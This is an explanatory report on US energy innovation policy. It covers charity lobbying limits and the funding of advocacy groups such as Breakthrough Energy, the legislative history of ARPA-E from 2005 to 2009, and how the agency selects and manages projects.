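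Grant descriptions reflect these rules. Hewlett's 2017 grant was for the BPC and the AEIC to "educate decision-makers" about the economic effects of DOE research. Such a grant is legal, and the work it funds may well influence an appropriation, but the charity has to use other money if it asks for one.

### A charity with a $2 million budget

By default, a public charity may not devote a "substantial part" of its activities to lobbying. The law firm Venable's guide *Lobbying* (2026) calls this test vague. A charity can instead choose fixed spending limits under section 501(h) by filing a short form with the IRS. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, it may then spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that it spends on its charitable purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000, and 5 per cent of anything above $1.5 million,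 to a maximum of $1 million in total.

For a charity that spends $2 million, all of it on its charitable purposes, the sum is:

- $100,000 on the first $500,000
- $75,000 on the second
- $50,000 on the third
- $25,000 on the last

It may therefore spend $250,000 a year on lobbying, or one eighth of its budget. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also limits grass-roots lobbying to a quarter of that amount, or $62,500.

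Suppose the charity campaigns for research into storing heat. The costs below are invented and include staff time.

| Activity | Cost | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| A public report that weighs the evidence and recommends a larger budget | $300,000 | No, it is nonpartisan analysis |
| A briefing for congressional staff on the report's findings, with no view on any legislation | $20,000 | No |
| A second briefing that asks the staff to support a named bill | $15,000 | Yes, direct lobbying |
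| A letter to senators backing the bill | $5,000 | Yes, direct lobbying |
| An email asking supporters to phone their senators about the bill | $30,000 | Yes, grass-roots lobbying |

The charity has spent $370,000 on its campaign, but only $50,000 of that counts as lobbying, a fifth of what the law allows. It has to be careful about reusing the report, which cost $300,000 to write. If it later sends the report out with a request to call Congress, part of that cost may count as grass-roots lobbying, and the full $300,000 is far above the grass-roots limit.

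If the charity spent $300,000 on direct lobbying in one year, it would owe a 25 per cent tax on the $50,000 above its limit, or $12,500. It could lose its tax exemption if it spent more than $1.5 million on lobbying over four years, which is one and a half times its limit for that period.

These limits leave a small charity plenty of room to lobby. They are tighter for a large one, because the maximum is $1 million however much the charity spends. Congress set that figure in 1976 and hasn't raised it since. Adjusted for inflation, it would now be more than $5 million.

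### Advocacy nonprofits and companies

An organisation that wants to lobby more can use section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers social welfare groups. These groups may spend without limit on lobbying for their stated purpose, but donors can't deduct their gifts. Many charities have a sister organisation of this kind. The BPC has BPC Action, which does "aggressive advocacy" according to the American Energy Innovation Council's 2020 report. ClearPath, a conservative clean energy group, has ClearPath Action. ClearPath's founder, Jay Faison, sat on the council by 2020.

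Breakthrough Energy, which has no connection to the Breakthrough Institute, worked through a charity, a 501(c)(4) group and a company. ProPublica's *Breakthrough Energy Action Inc*, a collection of the 501(c)(4) group's tax filings, shows spending of about $134 million from the first filing, for the year to June 2021, to the end of 2024. Most of that money had little to do with research budgets. Kindora's *Breakthrough Energy Action* lists the group's grants for the 2024 tax year, which the site labels 2025. The largest was $10.5 million to the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that mostly endorses Democrats. ClearPath Action received $1.9 million, BPC Action $518,000 and the centrist think tank Third Way $200,000. These three all worked on energy innovation policy, and together they received about 9 per cent of the $29.5 million the group gave away that year.

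Only part of the group's own funding is traceable. Grantable's *Breakthrough Energy Action Inc* lists $53.8 million in grants to the group, nearly all from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a major funder of AI safety research. The group reported about $154 million in contributions over the same period, so about $100 million came from donors these records don't identify. The Congressional Research Service (2010) explains that nonprofits must report large donors to the IRS, but the public generally can't see the names.

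The Clean Future Forum is another large supporter of ClearPath's charity. Kindora's *Clean Future Forum Inc* lists a $4.95 million grant to the charity in the forum's most recent filing, and several grants to the BPC. The stated purpose is to provide policymakers with "thoughtful educational resources", almost the same language that Hewlett used.

Breakthrough's company, Breakthrough Energy LLC, employed its own lobbyists. Companies can lobby as much as they like, but they have to report each quarter what they spent and which issues they lobbied on. According to ProPublica, the company spent about $4 million from April 2021 to early 2024, or roughly $340,000 a quarter. The issues included DOE appropriations, hydrogen, tax credits and the climate law that Congress passed in 2022. One of its lobbyists, Matthew Rimkunas, had been deputy chief of staff to Senator Lindsey Graham. Federal rules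 barred him from lobbying the Senate until September 2022, and a colleague handled that work until then.

Gates could withdraw his money more easily than the groups he funded could replace it. Breakthrough Energy closed its policy arm in 2025, and Heatmap News reported that Breakthrough's grants had helped pay for Third Way's energy team.

### Investors who asked for public money

Several of the people who asked for larger budgets owned stakes in companies that could benefit. In 2010, the AEIC proposed its New Energy Challenge Program and gave advanced nuclear plants as an example. Gates was already backing TerraPower, a company that designs such reactors. In his testimony, Holliday introduced Gates as the chairman of Microsoft and Doerr as a partner at Kleiner Perkins, but did not mention their energy investments.

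In 2016 Gates, Doerr and other investors started Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a $1 billion fund for clean energy companies. The American Energy Innovation Council congratulated its own members in *AEIC Praises Breakthrough Energy Ventures' Commitment to Commercializing Public Energy Research* (2016) and said the fund would build on public investments in research. Critics would say that under this arrangement taxpayers bear the early risk so that investors can profit later. The profile *Breakthrough Energy* on InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists the fund's billionaire investors alongside the organisation's policy teams and lobbyists.

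In 2020, six of the American Energy Innovation Council's 11 members led companies with a direct interest in energy spending: three electricity suppliers, the oil company Shell, the industrial gas supplier Air Liquide and General Atomics, which works on nuclear technology. In its report that year, the council recommended spending the extra money on demonstration and deployment projects, the kind such companies build.

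The American Energy Innovation Council's *New Members to Join Expanded Energy Innovation Council* (2020) announced that Gates and Doerr were moving to emeritus status that August. In October, DOE chose TerraPower as one of two companies for its Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program, with an initial $80 million each. Breakthrough Energy's company later lobbied Congress for more money for the same programme, according to its reports for early 2024. Those reports disclosed the lobbying, and Gates's role in TerraPower was public. But lobbying reports list issues and programmes, not the investments of the lobbyist's employer, so readers can see the connection only if they already know about Gates's role in TerraPower.

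The advocates' main defence is that private money wasn't enough. In 2024 Breakthrough Energy proposed Fast Track, a $200 million DOE programme to help new technologies reach the market. The proposal's lead author told Fieseler (2024), in *Bill Gates-led think tank urges DOE revamp to boost clean tech*, that the plan could "bridge gaps where no support currently exists". Breakthrough had also put its own investors' money into the problem. Its Catalyst fund raised more than $1 billion for first-of-a-kind projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bill Gates' Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026), and had backed only 10 startups when it stopped making new investments. This record supports the claim that such projects need more capital than private investors will provide. It also shows how much those investors had at stake in Washington, since the fund stopped investing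 just as the Trump administration's policies were weakening the market for climate startups.

A second defence is that most research money goes through open competitions, so campaigning for a bigger total doesn't direct money to any one company. This defence is weaker when fewer companies can win. Suppose an investor's companies usually get 2 per cent of ARPA-E's award money. An extra $100 million for the agency would then bring them about $2 million. But if one of those companies is among only two in a reactor programme, an extra $100 million for that programme could bring it $50 million.

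The conflict of interest is therefore a weak objection to the AEIC's request for ARPA-E and a much stronger one to its request for large demonstration plants. It doesn't disprove the argument for public money in either case, because that argument rests on the two market failures. But members of Congress had good reason to want a cost estimate for those plants from someone who didn't hope to build one.

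## Getting ARPA-E written into law and funded, 2005 to 2009

ARPA-E began with a request from Congress rather than a foundation's campaign. Four members asked the National Academies how to keep the American economy competitive, and the Academies proposed 20 actions, including a new energy agency. The agency awarded its first grants four years later, with money from a law meant to fight a recession.

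### The request and the committee

The National Academies are private bodies that advise the federal government on science, engineering and medicine. In May 2005 they held a meeting to plan a study of American competitiveness. Lamar Alexander, the Republican chairman of the Senate's energy subcommittee, spoke at the meeting and asked them to choose a committee of experts to recommend specific steps. He and Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat, put the request in writing on 27 May. Sherwood Boehlert and Bart Gordon, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Science Committee, then sent their own letter. The Academies paid for the study themselves, according to the preface to the final edition of their report, *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* (2007).

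Norman Augustine chaired the committee of 20, which included the heads of Intel, DuPont and ExxonMobil, several university presidents and three Nobel laureates. One of the laureates was Steven Chu, a physicist who ran DOE's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The committee finished in ten weeks and released its report on 12 October 2005, according to *New Academies Report on Ensuring America's Economic Future* (2005), from the American Institute of Physics' news service.

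The committee spent little of that time on energy. It consulted 66 experts in five groups, none of which was about energy. It took no outside advice or testimony on the proposed agency, according to the staff briefing in the House Committee on Science's hearing record, *Should Congress Establish "ARPA-E," the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy?* (2006).

The committee wanted DOE to copy DARPA, the defence research agency. ARPA-E would have no laboratories and a very small staff, who would leave after three or four years. It would pay universities, companies and others for risky early research of the kind that large industrial laboratories used to do. Its budget would be $300 million in the first year and rise to $1 billion within five or six years, when the government would evaluate the agency. The committee based these sums on the budgets of other new research programmes and "the importance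 of the task at hand", not on any estimate of what the research would cost or return.

ARPA-E was the only one of the 20 actions that the committee did not support unanimously. Lee Raymond, the head of ExxonMobil and the only member from the energy industry, opposed further government involvement in energy markets. At least one other member had doubts, because DARPA develops technology for the government to buy and ARPA-E would not.

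### From report to law

Politicians took up the idea quickly. In November 2005 Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, included a DARPA-like energy initiative in her party's innovation agenda, and several bills followed.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4435 | Gordon | An agency to help cut energy imports by 20 per cent in ten years | Gordon reintroduced it in 2007 |
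| S. 2196 | Clinton, Reid, Bingaman | An agency, plus prizes for new technology | Did not become law |
| S. 2197 | Domenici, Bingaman, Alexander, Mikulski | An office under DOE's under secretary for science | Did not become law |
| H.R. 6203 | House bill, 2006 | A further Academies study of the idea | Passed the House but died in the Senate |
| H.R. 364 | Gordon, January 2007 | $300 million in 2008, rising to $915 million in 2013 | Led to the ARPA-E section of the final law |
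| S. 761 | Senate bill, 2007 | An agency with no stated budget | Passed the Senate in April 2007 |

The proposal met less resistance in the Senate. Gordon told the House committee that by March 2006 two-thirds of senators, split equally between the parties, had signed on to legislation based on the Academies' report. In the House, Boehlert supported most of the report but not ARPA-E, and he reminded his colleagues that the Academies had made "recommendations", not "commandments". When his committee met that year to amend an energy research bill, the draft only asked the Academies to study ARPA-E again. Gordon proposed an amendment to create the agency at once, but the committee rejected it on a voice vote, according to AIP's *Disagreement in House Science Committee Over ARPA-Energy Proposal* (2006).

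Democrats won control of the House that November, and Gordon became chairman of the committee. He reintroduced his bill on 10 January 2007. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Establishing the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E)* (2007) records an April hearing on it. The four witnesses, from a venture capital firm, two universities and a defence research institute, all supported such an agency but thought the proposed budget was too small.

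On 9 August 2007 President Bush signed the America COMPETES Act, a broad law on science, education and competitiveness that authorised ARPA-E. The law dropped Gordon's 20 per cent target. It directed the agency to help reduce energy imports and emissions, improve efficiency and keep the country ahead in energy technology.

### The objections and the answers to them

Boehlert thought ARPA-E would address the wrong problem. He pointed out that carmakers already had plenty of fuel-saving technology they weren't using, because buyers had little reason to want it at current oil prices. Without a change in the market, he said, developing new inventions would be like filling the warehouse of a company that had already gone out of business. Chu agreed that using energy more efficiently was mainly a matter of regulation and taxes, but argued that the country also needed new sources of energy. ARPA-E's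 supporters could do little about Boehlert's objection, since his committee had no authority over policies that would create demand.

Others doubted that the DARPA model would work for energy. The military is a likely buyer for DARPA's inventions and often cares little about price, while a new power source has to compete with coal. Judy Biggert, the Republican who chaired the House energy subcommittee, noted that the Department of Homeland Security had already copied DARPA, without success by most accounts. Samuel Bodman, Bush's energy secretary, suggested copying In-Q-Tel instead, a venture capital fund the CIA had set up to get new technology from small companies. Chu replied that In-Q-Tel invested in ideas already in business, so it did not suit early research.

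Supporters instead took the homeland security agency's experience as evidence that ARPA-E needed independence within DOE. William Bonvillian, who ran the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Washington office, told the House in 2007 that officials above the homeland security agency had limited its funding and effectively decided who got its awards. Gordon wanted ARPA-E's director to report directly to the energy secretary, not to an under secretary as the Academies had proposed, and the final law requires this. The law also gives ARPA-E a separate budget and exempts it from civil service hiring rules. These provisions made it harder for the rest of DOE to take over ARPA-E, but they did not help it find buyers for its inventions.

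The most persistent objection was that ARPA-E would take money from DOE's Office of Science. In early 2006 Bush proposed a 14 per cent increase for that office as part of a plan to double spending on basic physical science over ten years. Boehlert said Congress surely could not afford both the increase and ARPA-E. According to the Congressional Research Service, some witnesses at the congressional hearings opposed funding ARPA-E for the same reason. AIP's *ARPA-E Gains Momentum* (2007) reported that Bodman and John Marburger, the President's science adviser, sent congressional leaders a letter that year objecting to a "new bureaucracy" that would drain money from basic research.

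ARPA-E's supporters largely accepted that basic research should come first. The Academies had given higher priority to raising federal spending on basic research by 10 per cent a year for seven years, and Chu assured the House that the committee wanted ARPA-E to receive only new money. Gordon rejected the choice between ARPA-E and basic research, saying the real choice was between energy independence on one side and missile defence and more tax cuts on the other, according to Physics Today's *Politicians skeptical about need for ARPA-E* (2006).

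Congress placed the agency outside the Office of Science, "ostensibly" to protect that office's budget, according to *From the Hill* (2007) in Issues in Science and Technology. The law also set up a separate Treasury fund for ARPA-E and required its director to avoid duplicating other DOE work. But ARPA-E still had to compete with DOE's other programmes for money, because the same appropriations subcommittees divide a limited sum among them. Congress put ARPA-E's first regular funding, $15 million for 2009, in the Science appropriation, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

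Boehlert had also wanted the Academies to examine the idea before Congress created the agency. The law instead called for them to evaluate ARPA-E after it had operated for four years.

Bush still opposed ARPA-E when he signed the law creating it. In *Statement on Signing the America COMPETES Act*, Bush (2007) described it as an agency for "late-stage technology development" that the government should leave to private companies. This description was one-sided, because the Academies had proposed ARPA-E mainly for early research. But it had some basis in the law, which allowed the agency to spend up to half its money on working with outside groups to demonstrate technology and move it out of the laboratory. Supporters in Congress had also described the agency's job more broadly than the Academies had.

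### Eighteen months without money

The law authorised $300 million for fiscal 2008 and "such sums as are necessary" for the next two years, but Congress appropriated nothing for 2008. The timing was bad because Bush had sent Congress his budget request in February, before he signed the law, and the fiscal year began less than eight weeks after he signed it. Congress could still have added the money itself.

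Timing doesn't explain why the Bush administration requested nothing for ARPA-E for 2009 and took no steps to set it up. Bush had said when he signed the law that he would not propose "excessive or duplicative funding" for the programmes in it. Supporters already knew that an authorisation didn't guarantee funding. Congress had authorised $500 million for the homeland security agency for 2003, but the agency received only $38 million in 2007.

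The table compares the Academies' proposal with what happened, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Academies' proposal | Authorised | President's request | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 300 | none | none | none |
| 2008 | 500 | 300 | none | none |
| 2009 | 700 | no fixed sum | none | 415 |
| 2010 | 900 | no fixed sum | 10 | none |

The Academies had proposed $2.4 billion over these four years. ARPA-E received about a sixth of that, nearly all of it from a law nobody had foreseen in 2005.

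### The stimulus and the first grants

The financial crisis of 2008 led Congress to pass the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a stimulus law of about $787 billion, in February 2009. It included $400 million for ARPA-E, or about 0.05 per cent of the total. A regular spending law for the same year then provided another $15 million.

Gordon and his allies argued that the recession made research more urgent. *The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Energy*, a fact sheet from later that year, attributes about half of the previous 50 years' economic growth to new technology and presents ARPA-E as a source of "green" jobs. The argument is reasonable for the long run but weak as a case for stimulus, because research that takes years to reach the market does little to employ people during a recession. The stimulus law helped ARPA-E mainly by providing money on top of the regular budget, so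 the agency's $400 million did not have to come from the Office of Science.

The new administration was also friendlier to ARPA-E. President Obama had chosen Chu, a member of the committee that proposed the agency, as energy secretary, which put him in charge of the department that had to set it up. Obama announced the agency's launch on 27 April 2009 in a speech at the National Academy of Sciences, and DOE published the first call for proposals the same day.

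The call was open to almost any energy technology that promised a large improvement over existing ones. DOE expected most grants to be between $2 million and $5 million and to last no more than two years. To save applicants time, it first asked for a concept paper of at most eight pages. It received about 3,700, invited 334 full applications and chose 37 projects, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology (2010).

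Chu announced the awards, which totalled $151 million and averaged about $4.1 million, at Google's headquarters on 26 October 2009. Small businesses won 43 per cent of the awards, educational institutions 35 per cent and large companies 19 per cent, according to AIP's *ARPA-E Makes First Awards* (2009). The agency's first director, Arun Majumdar, started work that day, so others had run the competition.

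Four years and two weeks had passed since the Academies released their report:

- 22 months from the report to the law
- 18 months from the law to the stimulus money
- 8 months from the money to the first awards

These dates count the announcement as the first grant. By 15 January 2010 the agency had completed the contracts for 35 of the 37 projects, which was unusually fast for DOE. It faced a deadline of 30 September 2010 to commit the stimulus money.

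Congress gave the agency no additional money for 2010. House appropriators had rejected Obama's request for $10 million by the end of June 2009, months before the agency made its first awards. They said the stimulus money was enough for the time being and that their decision did not mean they lacked commitment to the agency.

### Who deserves the credit

The Academies' committee turned a much older idea into a specific plan and gave it credibility. Members of Congress had proposed a civilian technology agency in the late 1980s, and in 1992 Bill Clinton and Al Gore campaigned for one that would support research on renewable energy. From 1977 to 2000, DOE had its own small programme for unusual, high-risk energy ideas. Boehlert said that Congress had to treat ARPA-E "seriously and respectfully" because the proposal came from the Academies. That got it a hearing, but his committee still voted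 it down.

Legislators were involved from the start, since they had asked for the report. The House committee rejected Gordon's proposal in 2006, but a version of it became law in 2007, after he had become chairman. The arguments on each side had hardly changed, so the intervening election seems to have helped ARPA-E in the House more than any new evidence did.

The financial crisis explains the size and timing of ARPA-E's first budget, but Congress's decision to fund the agency at all depended on the 2007 law that had authorised it and on supporters in Congress and the new administration. Without the crisis, Obama might have requested a larger regular budget for ARPA-E, or Congress might have left it with $15 million. His request for 2010 doesn't show which would have happened, because he made it after the stimulus had passed.

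There is less evidence of what outside advocates did. John Denniston, a partner at John Doerr's firm, Kleiner Perkins, was one of the witnesses in April 2007. His own investments included clean energy companies. In April 2008, when ARPA-E had been written into law but not funded, about 500 people from business, government and universities met in Washington to review progress on the Academies' report as a whole. The National Math and Science Initiative, an education nonprofit, supported the meeting, according to MSPnet. The AEIC played no part because it wasn't formed until 2010.

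The hearings, laws and official histories show no foundation grant for a campaign to create or fund ARPA-E. The closest link is a list of promising technologies from the National Commission on Energy Policy, which the Hewlett Foundation and others had funded. The Academies' committee used the list to illustrate what the agency might support, but the plan for the agency came from the committee. Hearing records don't usually show who funds the groups working behind the scenes, so some foundation money may have helped. Even so, ARPA-E's creation is not good evidence that philanthropy can get Congress to set up a research agency.

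## Designing and running the agency

ARPA-E leaves most decisions about research to its program directors, technical experts who normally serve a single three-year term. Each usually designs one programme, recommends which projects to fund and manages them. A typical programme awards about $30 million, and the agency had only 16 program directors in 2016, so its record depends heavily on whom it hires.

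### From a neglected problem to a set of grants

In 2010 ARPA-E opened the Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation (BEEST) programme, which aimed to make electric cars affordable. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) gives its targets and the number of applications. The steps given here follow the National Academies' 2017 description of the agency's usual process, and some may have differed in 2010.

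A program director begins by looking for "white space", a technical area that neither companies nor other government programmes are likely to fund. The director reads, visits laboratories and asks officials elsewhere in DOE what they already support. One early program director spent six months doing this for power grids. A program director said that blank stares from DOE colleagues were a good sign, as was being told that an idea would never work.

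The program director then invites scientists, engineers and business people to a workshop to discuss how good the best existing technology is and which targets would be hard but possible to reach. The other program directors challenge the resulting plan in a debate the agency calls "constructive confrontation", and the agency's director decides whether to go ahead. The whole process can take up to 18 months of the program director's three-year term.

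In the BEEST call, ARPA-E asked for battery systems that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 per litre, and cost $250 per kilowatt-hour or less. Lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour at the time. A 40-kilowatt-hour car battery that met the targets would weigh less than 200 kilograms and cost at most $10,000, compared with $32,000 to $48,000 for existing ones. Applicants could propose a new chemistry, a new design or a new way of manufacturing.

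Outside experts score each applicant's concept paper, weighting likely impact and technical merit equally, before the agency invites full applications. BEEST received 74 full applications. Outside reviewers score each full application from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and its management plan. Applicants can read the comments and reply before the agency makes a decision, which DARPA does not allow.

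The program director recommends a list of proposals to fund to the agency's director, who nearly always accepts it. If a program director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, a colleague handles that proposal. ARPA-E chose nine of the 74 BEEST applications. The National Academies count ten BEEST projects in all, which received $32.4 million of the $35 million the agency had set aside.

ARPA-E and the winners then spend about three months negotiating a series of milestones, working backwards from the promised result. Some of these milestones decide whether the project continues. For example, a team that has promised a battery storing 200 watt-hours per kilogram might have to build a working cell that stores 150 by the fifteenth month or risk losing the rest of its money. Teams tend to suggest milestones they know they can meet, and the agency pushes for harder ones.

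The agency reserves the whole award at the start, so a later budget cut doesn't stop a project halfway. Recipients normally pay at least 20 per cent of the cost, though small businesses can pay 10 per cent and universities 5. They must also write a plan for bringing the technology to market, with help from the agency's commercial advisers.

During a project, teams report every quarter, and program directors visit and call. When a team misses a milestone, the agency can allow more time, change the goal, redirect the work or end the project. In its budget papers for fiscal 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) still described strict milestones and quick shifts of money as central to ARPA-E. But the DOE Office of Inspector General reported in *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) that ARPA-E did not always make the site visits its rules required to check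 that recipients followed the US manufacturing requirement.

### The powers the model needs

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) calls this way of running research the ARPA model. It compares ARPA-E with DARPA and identifies four elements they share. The table lists these elements beside ARPA-E's powers under its founding law and federal contracting law.

| Element | What it means in practice | Powers it depends on |
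|---|---|---|
| Organisational flexibility | Few layers of management, quick hiring, short terms | Up to 120 professional staff outside civil service rules, with pay up to the second-highest level for senior federal officials; freedom to use prizes and unusual contracts |
| Bottom-up programme design | Program directors choose the problem | Authority to create programmes; a budget that Congress does not divide by technology |
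| Discretion in selection | Reviewers advise but do not decide | Authority to recommend projects without following the scores |
| Active management | Staff change, extend or stop projects | Agreements that let staff intervene; authority to end projects |

The undivided budget matters because Congress and the White House budget office examine most DOE programmes line by line. If Congress had reserved ARPA-E's money for solar panels and biofuels, the agency could not have started a battery programme. Most ARPA-E awards are cooperative agreements, in which the agency expects to be substantially involved in the project, whereas a researcher with an ordinary grant largely runs the project alone.

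Short terms are supposed to make staff bolder. Career officials may avoid risky projects because a failure could damage their record, but program directors are leaving anyway. But they may leave before anyone knows whether their projects worked. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a program's failure need not affect its director's next job, although a good reputation among researchers helps in getting one.

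Azoulay and colleagues hypothesise that the four elements work best together. Choosing risky projects is less dangerous, for instance, if the agency can stop the ones that go badly. The history of earlier agencies doesn't show whether they are right. DOE's previous programme for high-risk ideas operated deep inside the department under civil service rules and produced no transformational results. But it had only $10 million to $11 million a year in the mid-1990s, so its failure may have been due more to its small budget than to how it was managed.

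Some of the best evidence against active management comes from Pierre Azoulay's own earlier work. He and two colleagues studied biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets them change direction as they like. These scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists with government grants for specific projects. Azoulay and colleagues respond that in an ARPA agency the program director does the exploring, by choosing the problem and a varied set of projects. That is plausible for batteries, where everyone can agree on what a better one would do, but less convincing where only the researchers understand the problem well enough to see when the plan should change.

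### How program directors used reviewers' advice

Goldstein and Kearney examined whether program directors follow reviewers even though they are free to ignore them, using the agency's internal records of 1,216 full proposals to its targeted programmes from 2009 to 2015. The proposals averaged three reviews each, and ARPA-E selected 31 per cent of them.

Goldstein and Kearney compared the agency's choices with a simple form of peer review, in which the proposals with the highest average scores win. BEEST had nine winners, so the nine highest-scoring proposals would have won. Goldstein and Kearney call a winner that would have lost under this rule "promoted". Among 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million in total, 55 per cent were promoted. If program directors had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 69 per cent. The directors therefore paid some attention to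 the scores but overruled them about half the time.

An extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. The increase would have been 47 percentage points if the agency had simply taken the top scorers. Scores for impact and technical merit helped to predict which proposals won, but scores for qualifications and management hardly did, although those two together made up 40 per cent of the total in most calls.

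Program directors also favoured proposals that divided the reviewers. By the study's estimate, a proposal with scores of 5, 4 and 3 was about 14 percentage points more likely to win than one with three 4s. The advantage seems to have come from having at least one enthusiastic reviewer, since a high top score improved a proposal's chances and a low bottom score did no measurable harm. The finding about enthusiastic reviewers is more robust than the one about disagreement, which loses statistical significance when the sample includes only proposals with three or more reviews.

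Goldstein and Kearney interviewed nine current and former staff, several of whom said they ignored the scores and read the comments. The study also found that proposals that reviewers called "creative" were more likely to win. This finding is weaker evidence, because only about 2 per cent of reviews used the word and it was one of 15 words tested.

Promoted projects did about as well as the other funded projects on early measures such as patents and publications. This suggests that overruling reviewers did not lower the quality of the portfolio in the short run. It doesn't prove that program directors chose better than reviewers would have, because nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals the directors rejected would have achieved. Kearney invests with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, according to the paper's disclosure.

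### How often projects changed

ARPA-E rarely ended projects early in its first years, despite its reputation for stopping those that aren't working. Its managers can end a stalled project quickly at their own discretion, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E can’t reach the promised land alone*. By May 2015 the agency had ended 21 of the roughly 400 projects it had funded, about 5 per cent, for missing milestones. Many of the others were still running, so the final share may have been higher.

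Program directors more often gave projects extra time. In Goldstein and Kearney's sample of 165 projects, the average project was supposed to last 2.2 years but took 2.7, and the average award grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. Azoulay and colleagues also report that ARPA-E was more likely to expand budgets and timelines than to cut them.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), a separate study of the agency's internal data, found that staff changed projects frequently, timelines most of all. They were more likely to change a project that was performing poorly than one that was performing well. Projects that ARPA-E had shortened or cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Program directors may therefore have identified the weaker projects correctly. But the cuts may also have caused some of the difference, for example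 if teams lost staff once they knew their money would end early.

The evidence fits a modest claim about active management, that program directors watched projects closely and adjusted them often. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the agency ruthlessly moved money from failing projects to successful ones.

### Which fields suit the model

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits a field that meets three conditions:

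- It has a clear mission, with goals and progress that people can measure.
- Its technologies exist but are young and have a lot of room to improve.
- The wider innovation system neglects them, so that good ideas don't reach the market on their own.

The ARPA model needs measurable goals, so it does not suit much of basic science. High energy physics, for example, has no practical target that a program director could work backwards from. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that the model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, a federal effort to transform understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand.

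A good target can be useful outside the programme that set it. ARPA-E limited a 2010 programme on storing electricity for the grid to technologies with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues say this figure became the industry's benchmark, though they cite only one battery maker as an example.

The second condition comes from a common pattern in technology. Progress is slow while few people are working on a new idea, speeds up as researchers solve its basic problems, and slows again as the technology nears its limits. Performance plotted against research effort follows an S-shaped curve. The ARPA model is meant for technologies near the start of the curve, where a few million dollars can show whether an idea deserves more funding. Companies already have reason to improve products further along the curve.

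It is hard to predict how much more an older technology can improve. Lithium-ion prices fell by roughly 90 per cent during the 2010s, to well below BEEST's target of $250 per kilowatt-hour. A new battery that met the target could still have been too expensive by the time it was ready.

Energy meets the condition about neglect for the same reasons that advocates originally gave for public funding. Azoulay and colleagues contrast it with the drug industry, where a small company can take a new medicine through early trials and then sell itself to a large one that pays for the rest. Energy start-ups have no route as well established.

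Some experts would add a customer to the list. The economist David Mowery told Congress in 2006 that DARPA owed its success partly to having one customer, the military. Azoulay and colleagues disagree, because the armed forces now buy only a small share of the computers and chips that DARPA helped to develop, yet the agency still influences those technologies. But the military can matter a great deal without being the largest customer. Bonvillian and Van Atta point out in *ARPA-E and DARPA* that military purchases often create the first market for a DARPA technology, an advantage that ARPA-E lacks.

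These conditions are informed judgments based mainly on two agencies, and nobody has tested them by comparing many fields. Still, they explain why ARPA-E's record is a poor argument for funding all research this way. When the British government was considering its own version, Anna Goldstein said in a University of Cambridge announcement that the model was "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that there was no evidence it would work well as a general fund for science and technology. Even ARPA-E's open calls, which account for about a third of its funding, accept only energy projects.

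However, the agency's mission has grown to include dealing with radioactive waste and making energy infrastructure more resilient, according to the law as quoted in ARPA-E's call for proposals, *Spurring Projects to Advance Energy Research and Knowledge Swiftly (SPARKS)*. Both are practical problems, but a longer list of goals gives program directors less guidance on what to leave out.

### SCALEUP

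ARPA-E's ordinary awards usually take a technology as far as a laboratory prototype, and the agency expects others to fund the work after that. Its advisers introduce teams to investors, and teams can exhibit at its yearly summit, which draws about 2,000 people. Many companies still struggle to raise enough for a factory or a large trial. The study announced by the University of Cambridge concluded that ARPA-E's support alone did not get start-ups across the "valley of death" between prototype and commercial product.

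The agency added SCALEUP (Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy technologies with Untapped Potential) to help with this stage. The program gives larger awards to teams that ARPA-E has funded before, to help them show that their technology works outside the laboratory at a reasonable cost. By mid-2021 it had awarded $70 million to ten companies, according to St. John in *ARPA-E’s new focus*.

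One of them, Natron Energy, received $19.9 million for its sodium-ion batteries. It was already running a pilot plant and planned to use the money for an assembly line that it could copy up to 20 times in a full-sized factory. Investors and lenders could see how reliably the line ran and what each battery cost. Another, LongPath Technologies, wanted to monitor methane leaks over a wide area to prove that continuous monitoring would save oil and gas companies money. Such companies might next borrow from DOE's loan office, which had about $40 billion for energy projects.

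The current version, ARPA-E's *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential (SCALEUP) Ready*, offers awards of $5 million to $20 million and closes in September 2029. The largest award would fund about seven ARPA-E grants at the 2017 average of $2.7 million. SCALEUP thus uses money that could have paid to test several new ideas, and it moves the agency closer to the late-stage work that President Bush thought private companies should fund.

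The agency has years of reports on the teams that apply for more funding, so it knows more about them than a new investor would. But it has a motive to rescue its own earlier choices. Program directors' short terms reduce that risk, since the director who first backed a company has often left by the time the company asks for more.

### FASTER

ARPA-E has also been looking for quicker ways to test early ideas. If an idea doesn't fit an existing programme, its inventor may have to wait for an open call or for a program director to spend a year or more designing a suitable programme. In December 2026 the agency launched FASTER, a trial of a different approach to exploratory research. FASTER is meant to speed up funding decisions, develop scientific talent and find opportunities beyond the agency's established programmes, according to *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough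 Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026).

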